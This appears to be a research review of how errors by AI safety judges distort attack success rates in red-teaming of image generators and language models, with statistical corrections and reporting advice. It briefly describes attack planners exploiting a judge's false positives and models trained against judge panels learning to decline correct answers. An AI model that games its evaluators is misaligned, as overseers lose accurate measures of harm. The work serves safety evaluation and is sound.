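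These accuracies were measured on answers that people labelled only after another judge, StrongReject, had flagged them as harmful. This selection removed most refusals and other easy cases, and StrongReject had misjudged every harmless answer that remained. The same judges would probably do much better on unselected answers. The labelled set is more like the output of a red-teaming search, which also keeps what a judge has flagged.

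The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in the text but 53% in a caption, both a little better than a coin flip. It reports that accuracy rises to 70% when the test keeps only the 41 types of harmful request on which judges are most reliable.

The errors also changed the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N, which samples many variants of a request and needs only one success, had the highest success rate in the paper's main example, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. Selection would be expected to have this effect, because an attack that submits more answers gives the judge more chances to make a false positive. The correction doesn't account for violations the judge missed, so the corrected ranking may also be wrong.

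There is less evidence that the attacks came to exploit the judges' weaknesses. As the attacks progressed, people did not rate the answers as more harmful, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. Choosing only flagged answers probably also made the harm ratings higher at the start, which left them less room to rise.

The researchers suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting a success. If the judge's precision is 30%, a single flagged answer has a 30% chance of being harmful. Five have an 83% chance of including at least one harmful answer if the judge's errors are independent, but a lower chance if it repeats the same mistake on that request.

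### Whether more judges help

A planner might find it harder to exploit several judges at once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures how far a panel agrees with a concordance score:

concordance = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of judges that flag the output. *H* is its entropy, which is highest when the panel is evenly split. With four judges, the possible results are:

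| Judges that flag the output | *H*(*p*) | Concordance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 or 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single dissenting judge lowers the score from 1 to 0.19. The score doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right, so four judges that all flag a harmless answer get the maximum. In practice, the judges were almost unanimous on several types of request but consistently disagreed with people.

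When three of the four judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too. Three of the judges had published accuracies of 51% to 59% overall, but 17% to 30% on answers that the other judges all got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel provides:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In a test of judging how pairs of sentences relate, nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6 votes.

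Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and smaller open models did better, at 71.3%, but the difference is small for a test of this size.

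A model rewarded by a panel of judges can learn the errors that most of the judges share. Yue and Vance trained their two models with a majority vote of five judges and found almost the same loss of correct answers as with a single strict judge. The models declined to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, because most of the judges rejected the same correct answers.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found 75% to 84% agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and six other VLMs on 582 images. This is reasonable evidence against a loophole that exists only in Gemini, but many of the agreements can be cases where the models make the same error.

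The published figures allow an estimate of how many. When two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of images on which both are wrong is therefore:

both wrong = (errors of judge A + errors of judge B − disagreements) ÷ 2

At the usual threshold, Gemini made about 112 errors, calculated from its precision and recall, and GPT-4.1-mini made about 96. The two disagreed on about 93 images, so both were wrong on about 58, or 10% of the set. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 19.

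| Second judge | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Images on which both are wrong | Correlation of errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84% | 58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 83% | 51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78% | 62 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 52 | 0.35 |
| Pixtral Large | 75% | 63 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 46 | 0.26 |

The last two columns are estimates from rounded figures. Some of the shared errors may also be images where the human labellers disagreed with each other.

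A second judge is still useful. Gemini alone was right on about 81% of the images, and when it and GPT-4.1-mini agreed, they were right about 88% of the time. Testers could have people review the disagreements first. They would also need to check a sample of the agreements, since about one in eight of those was wrong.

### One model family as planner and judge

A planner and a judge from the same model family often share training data and methods, so they may have learned similar criteria for a violation. The planner might then propose more scenes that the judge over-scores. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, *p* and *f* would be high together, which would increase exposure. Lyu and colleagues mention this possibility for text but did not test it with models from the same family.

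Several studies have found that judges favour text from models in their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of the same preference among Qwen VLMs when they judged generated text. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, even after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate.

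Other evidence is less clear. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own output in its data, but cites another experiment in which models from the same family as the judge gained 3.4 to 8.4 points. *Play Favorites* also found that one small Llama model scored its own text lower than expected.

Studies also disagree about whether judges from the same family are more likely to make the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on general questions, with correlations of 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies. In the RISE image estimates, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared slightly more of its errors with GPT-4.1-mini than with the newer Gemini model. Choosing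 a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

A judge's preference for familiar text may matter little in a system like RISE, where the judge sees the image and the criterion but not the planner's prompt. Any bias the two models share would have to affect the result through the planner's choice of scene. The judge's written reasons could strengthen that bias, since a planner from the same model family might interpret them as the judge does. If the judge also read the prompt, the preference could affect its judgments more directly.

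None of the image studies discussed here isolates the effect. The main RISE experiments pair a Qwen planner with a Gemini judge. RISE also tests other planners, including DeepSeek and Gemma models, but scores them all with the same judge. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, and Gemma's success rate was slightly lower than Qwen's. This is weak evidence about shared bias, because the planners may also differ in ability and people didn't label the results separately for each planner.

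A suitable experiment would take one planner and one judge from each of two model families, A and B, and have each planner optimise against each judge with the same number of calls. People would then label random samples from all four searches. Suppose planner A gets false positives on 20% of acceptable images with judge A and 12% with judge B, while planner B gets 15% and 13%. Judge A gives more false positives than judge B with both planners, but the gap is 8 percentage points for planner A and only 2 for planner B. That 6-point difference would be evidence of a family effect, provided it recurred in repeated searches and with other pairs of families.

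## How judge errors change the attack success rate

A judge's errors distort the attack success rate (ASR) even when no planner has learned to exploit them. Missed violations lower the rate and false positives raise it, and the two rarely cancel out. On well-protected generators, where violations are rare, false positives usually have the larger effect.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

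Let *p* be the true share of attempts that produce a violation. The judge flags a share *Se* of the violations (its recall, which statisticians call sensitivity). It correctly passes a share *Sp* of all other attempts (its specificity, or one minus the false positive rate). The observed rate *q* adds the correct flags to the false ones:

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Suppose a generator returns 10,000 images and 1% of them are violations. A judge with 84% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 84 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable images. The observed rate is 5.8%, nearly six times the true rate, and precision is 14.5%. If 20% of the images were violations, the same judge would produce an observed rate of 20.8%, with a precision of 81%.

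The direction of the error depends on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below this value, and too low when it is above:

(1 − *Sp*) ÷ ((1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*))

The judge in the example would report the correct attack success rate if the true rate were about 24%. It makes generators with higher rates look safer than they are, reporting 52.4% when the true rate is 60%, and makes those with lower rates look less safe.

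Judge errors also make progress look smaller. If a developer halved the true attack success rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate would fall only from 6.6% to 5.8%.

### Why the safer target can look worse

Judge errors can even reverse the ranking of two targets. Suppose target A has a true rate of 2% and target B has a true rate of 1%. The judge finds 80% of the violations from both, but its false positive rate is 1% on A and 5% on B. The observed rates are then 2.6% for A and 5.8% for B, so B looks more than twice as unsafe as A even though its true rate is half of A's.

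A single judge can produce this result even if it treats both targets' images the same way. For example, it might wrongly flag 5% of the acceptable images from either target, while A blocks four fifths of the requests that don't end in a violation. A blocked request leaves no image to flag, so only 1% of A's non-violating attempts become false positives. B then looks worse partly because it returns more harmless images.

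A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected observed rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the second.

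In work on language models, two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe way of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made such errors on other models. Image generators may well differ in similar ways. In the labelled nudity sets from the RISE study, Gemini's false positive rate ranged from 13% to 25%, depending on the generator.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

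*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the first example, this gives (0.0579 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.84 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0079 ÷ 0.79, or 1%. With the correct error rates for each target, it also restores the right order of A and B.

When the true rate is low, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can change the corrected result a lot, because the correction subtracts the false positive rate from an observed rate that is only slightly higher. If the testers estimated the false positive rate at 4% instead of 5%, they would get a true rate of 2.2%. If they estimated it at 6%, they would get a rate below zero. They would have to label about 1,800 acceptable images to estimate a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

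When the judge is weak, the correction also magnifies errors in the observed rate. The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags violations and acceptable images equally often. The correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1 ÷ *J*. On the DALL·E 3 nudity images, NudeNet's *J* was only about 0.06, so the correction would multiply such an error by about 16.

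Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows with real data that judge errors can reverse a comparison between two models. He compared two language models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the true answers are known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but 12.7 points less accurate according to one judge's raw verdicts.

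Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind Qwen with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference near zero, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so the correction had very little information to recover.

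A red-teaming study takes the same risk if it measures a judge's error rates on images from one generator and applies them to another. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them. At low success rates, however, the corrected rates can be seriously wrong even when that difference is small. In the example of A and B, *J* is 0.79 for A and 0.75 for B. Correcting both targets with A's error rates would give 2.0% for A and 6.0% for B, which is still the wrong order. It is therefore worth comparing the false positive rates themselves.

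The Rogan–Gladen formula can fail when the error rates come from an unsuitable sample, as the RISE results show. In the first stage of the search on DALL·E 3, Gemini flagged 11.84% of prompts, and people confirmed violations for 5.16%. With the recall and false positive rate from the labelled DALL·E 3 images, the formula gives a success rate of about −2%. This is probably mainly because the labelled set over-represents high-scoring images, so its false positive rate of 13% is much too high for the whole run. The run also includes blocked requests, which can't be false positives.

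### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach estimates how far the judge's total is from the human total, without estimating recall or specificity. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a random sample of the images and the judge scores all of them:

PPI estimate = judge's rate on all images + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 5.8% of 2,000 images. In a random sample of 250 of them, the judge flags 14 (5.6%) and human reviewers find 3 violations (1.2%). The corrected estimate of the attack success rate is 5.8% + (1.2% − 5.6%) = 1.4%.

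A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and decides how much weight to give the judge:

PPI++ estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all images − judge's rate on the sample)

PPI++ sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the judge from the first example and a true rate of 1%, Fiedler's formula gives a λ of about 0.14. The estimate is then 1.2%, almost exactly the human rate. As a judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. This makes PPI++ much more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when *J* is small. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, although it exaggerated the difference (14.9 points instead of 4.8).

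*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen and PPI-style estimates mathematically and gives conditions under which the PPI-style estimates have strictly lower variance in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) classifies methods by whether they model the judge's error rates, as Rogan–Gladen does and PPI does not.

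Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the share of violations in the labelled images differs from the share in the run. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the true rate at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the estimates from PPI and a precision-based method did not.

The effect is large at the low violation rates typical of red-teaming. The table uses the earlier example of a judge with 84% recall and a 5% false positive rate, in a run where 1% of images are violations. It assumes that the labelled sets are large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

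| Method | Labels from a random sample of the run | Labels from a set with 20% violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| PPI | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Observed rate × precision | 0.8% | 4.7% |

Rogan–Gladen works in the last column only because the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same in both sets. A red-teaming search can change these rates by favouring images that the judge gets wrong. If the search raised the false positive rate from 5% to 10%, the observed rate would be 10.7%, and a correction that still assumed 5% would give 7.3% instead of 1%. A random sample from the run itself avoids this problem because it contains the same kinds of images.

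### The uncertainty from a small labelled sample

A corrected rate can look precise when it isn't. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the number of images the judge scores (*n*), the number of labelled acceptable images (*m*₀) and the number of labelled violations (*m*₁):

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *m*₀ + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

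For the same judge and a true attack success rate of 1%, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 5% when the judge scores 2,000 images and its error rates are estimated from 200 labelled acceptable images and 50 labelled violations. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, so having the judge score more images would barely narrow the interval.

Most of the labels should therefore go to acceptable images. In this case, Lee and colleagues' approximate rule for dividing the labels gives a ratio of about nine acceptable images to each violation. The full variance formula gives an even higher ratio.

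It may be better to calculate the final rate from human labels alone. If people labelled 250 random images from the run, the uncertainty would be only about 1.2 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited images. A judge that correctly classifies 95% of violations and 95% of acceptable images is more precise only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 1%, the judge would need to classify about 99% of each correctly.

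Current judges often fall short of this. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, and none was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier text benchmark.

PPI++ uses the judge's verdicts only as far as they help, and they help less when violations are rare. In the running example, the verdicts could reduce the variance of the human estimate by at most 11% at a true rate of 1%, but by about 61% at a true rate of 20%, which is equivalent to having two and a half times as many human labels. At low rates, the judge is still useful for guiding the search and finding examples, but it adds little to measuring how common violations are.

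### Multiplying by precision

Some studies use a simpler correction and multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision. If the precision comes from the same run, the result is the share of attempts that were violations and that the judge flagged:

*q* × precision = *p* × *Se*

In the first example, this is 5.8% × 14.5% = 0.84%, slightly below the true 1% because the judge missed 16% of the violations. Dividing by recall would restore the true rate, but the correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* omits this step.

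Using precision measured on a different set of images is riskier. Precision rises with the base rate of violations, so a figure from a set with more violations leaves too many false positives in the corrected attack success rate. Precision can also fall during a search if the planner learns to produce images that the judge scores too high.

RISE's human-reviewed nudity results provide a check on this correction. In the second stage on DALL·E 3, Gemini counted 24.44% of prompts as successes, and human reviewers confirmed success for 13.33% of prompts. The confirmed rate is 0.55 times Gemini's rate, but Gemini's precision on the labelled DALL·E 3 images was 0.67, so multiplying by precision would have given 16.4%. The table shows the same comparison for all four targets, with the second stage labelled "final".

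| Target and stage | Judge's rate | Human-confirmed rate | Ratio | Precision on labelled images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DALL·E 3, search | 11.84% | 5.16% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| DALL·E 3, final | 24.44% | 13.33% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Nano Banana 2, search | 10.28% | 5.72% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Nano Banana 2, final | 15.80% | 9.47% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-Image-2, search | 2.32% | 1.52% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-2, final | 5.06% | 3.27% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
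| Leonardo.ai, search | 46.10% | 40.1% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The correction works well on three of the four targets but overstates the rate on DALL·E 3. The good matches may be partly due to overlap, since some of the labelled images came from RISE's own output. The ratio is also calculated over prompts, while precision is calculated over images, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

Even the human-confirmed rates leave out violations that Gemini didn't flag. If Gemini had found 70% of the successful prompts in the final DALL·E 3 stage, the same as its recall on labelled images, the true rate would be about 19%. This estimate is rough because Gemini has several chances to find a violation with three images per prompt, but the labelled set probably overstates its recall on single images.

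These rates are also uncertain because there are few prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues point out that a confidence interval should use the number of prompts, not the number of calls to the target. At three calls per prompt, the 1,500 calls in the final DALL·E 3 stage cover about 500 prompts, so the 95% interval around 13.33% is about 10.6% to 16.6%. Using all 1,500 calls as the sample size would make it look narrower, at 11.7% to 15.1%. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because prompts written from the same five sets of instructions are not independent.

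### The adjusted results for other categories

For violence, self-harm and hate, Gemini flagged too many images for people to review them all, so Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied most of the rates by Gemini's precision. Each cell shows Gemini's rate followed by the adjusted rate.

| Generator | Self-injury | Graphic violence | Hate | Suicide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DALL·E 3 | 1.8% → 0.9% | 10.1% → 5.4% | 69.9% → 32.9% | 21.4% → 10.1% |
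| Nano Banana 2 | 50.5% → 47.0% | 54.9% → 20.9% | 33.6% → 21.3% | 15.0% → 9.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 14.3% → 11.2% | 38.1% → 19.1% | 51.7% → 31.0% | 12.3% → 7.4% |

The 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3 is the exception, because people reviewed all of the flagged images behind it.

Adjusting for judge errors changes some conclusions. By the judge's rates, Nano Banana 2 is slightly weaker against graphic violence than against self-injury. After adjustment, its attack success rate for self-injury is more than twice its rate for graphic violence. The large gap between Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 on graphic violence also almost disappears.

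For suicide on DALL·E 3, the adjustment may go in the wrong direction. Gemini found only 37% of the violations in that labelled set. Dividing the adjusted 10.1% by this recall gives about 27%, above the judge's raw rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives about 40% from the same labels. None of these estimates is reliable, because the set has only 19 violations and the error rates are for images rather than prompts. Still, they show that the raw rate isn't necessarily too high.

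The figures for hate and suicide on the two newer generators are also uncertain. Each precision comes from only 30 high-scoring images, and at that sample size a precision of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.75. Because of this uncertainty alone, the adjusted rate for suicide on Nano Banana 2 could be from about 6% to 11%.

These rates don't allow a fair ranking of the generators. A different planner, GPT-4.1, produced the DALL·E 3 results for self-injury and graphic violence. The runs for hate and suicide stopped after about 1,500 calls on DALL·E 3 and 1,000 on the other two.

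### Why rates from different papers are rarely comparable

Published success rates on DALL·E 3 include 85.71% for FGPI, 31.33% for RPG-RT and 13.33% for RISE. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that papers reporting such rates differ in the target version, the number of attempts, the unit they count, the content category and the judge, so these figures don't establish that FGPI is the strongest attack.

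Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and set two conditions for comparing two rates. The probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. Comparing a two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with a three-year rate for another fails the first condition, even if both rates are accurate. In red-teaming, a better judge can't fix a comparison that fails this condition.

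In a published comparison of attacks on language models, one method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. But the first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the second had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better.

A high attack success rate is also weak evidence about safety when few of the prompts are clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another benchmark. They concluded that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

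The definition of success may also be unclear. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates three images for each prompt and labels them with NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images. Its printed definition counts a prompt as successful if none of the three images is flagged as unsafe. This contradicts the paper's stated aim of making the generator produce unsafe images, so "none" is probably a mistake for "at least one".

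The wording of the definition greatly affects the attack success rate. If each image had an independent 30% chance of being flagged, the rate would be 34% under the printed definition, 66% if one flagged image were enough, and under 3% if all three had to be flagged. Only the program that calculated the rates, or its records, could show which definition the team used.

*AutoPrompt* also tests each generator on prompts that had previously failed against it. The reported success rates for nudity range from 30.5% to 70.5% across four protected generators. These rates are a reasonable test of whether the method can turn failures into successes, but they are a poor basis for ranking the generators because each comes from a different selection of prompts.

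| Study | Unit | Attempts per unit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI | One run | Several rounds of rewriting | Detectors label the prompt safe and the image unsafe |
| RPG-RT, as reproduced for RISE | One prompt | 30 calls | NudeNet flags at least one image |
| AutoPrompt | One prompt | Three images | Unclear from the printed definition |
| RISE, human-confirmed | One prompt | Three images | Gemini flags an image and people confirm an explicit violation |

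A success rate for "OpenAI's image generator" would also mean very little without the model, the moderation setting and the date. GPT-Image-2 has two moderation settings, and "low" is much more permissive than the default "auto", which RISE used for its main results. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried 2,048 published prompts from an earlier method, DREAM. Gemini scored 0.8% of them as successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2.

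The choice of harm categories affects the attack success rate just as much. On DALL·E 3 alone, RISE's judge-scored rates run from 1.8% for self-injury to 69.9% for hate, so an average over categories mainly reflects which ones the testers included. A rate that counts unblocked requests can also be far higher than the rate of violations, as OpenAI's figures for its image models showed.

### What a report needs so that others can recompute its rate

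Fiedler and Chouldechova and colleagues both recommend that studies define exactly what they are estimating and report the judge's errors separately for each target. Chouldechova and colleagues add that problems with a published rate are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. For an image generator, a usable report would include:

- the target's name, version, moderation setting and test dates, and the rate for each category of content
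- the number of prompts, the attempts per prompt and the rule that turns several images into one success
- the number of requests the target blocked, with prompt refusals and withheld images listed separately where the product reveals the difference
- the judge's name and version, its criterion and threshold, and the number of images it refused or failed to score
- the number of images on each side of the threshold, preferably with results at neighbouring thresholds
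- human labels for flagged images, unscored images and a random sample of unflagged ones, with the size of each group and how the testers selected the sample
- a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample

Testers who can't publish the images or prompts can still publish these counts and an anonymous table of each image's prompt number, judge score and human label.

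The following invented run shows how others can recompute the rate from such a report. The testers send 1,000 prompts and request one image for each. The target blocks 400 of them.

| Group | Attempts | Human-labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked by the target | 400 | – | – | 0 |
| Flagged by the judge | 60 | 60 | 33 | 33 |
| Not scored by the judge | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
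| Not flagged | 520 | 130 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 43 | 49 |

People label one in four of the unflagged images, so each violation they find there counts as four. The estimated rate is 49 out of 1,000 attempts, or 4.9%.

A paper that omits the full counts could report several other rates from the same run. The judge's flags are 6.0% of all attempts and 10.3% of the 580 scored images. Counting only confirmed flags gives 3.3%, and dividing the estimated violations by the 600 returned images gives 8.2%. Each rate measures something different, and a reader with the table can calculate all of them.

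The sample of unflagged images is the easiest part to leave out because people will label most of them "acceptable". In this run, finding two violations among 130 images is consistent with about 2 to 28 violations among all 520, which would put the overall rate between 4.3% and 6.9%. Even if people had found none in the sample, there could still be about 12 among the 520. A larger sample would narrow the range, but without any sample the testers would have no evidence of how many violations the judge had missed.
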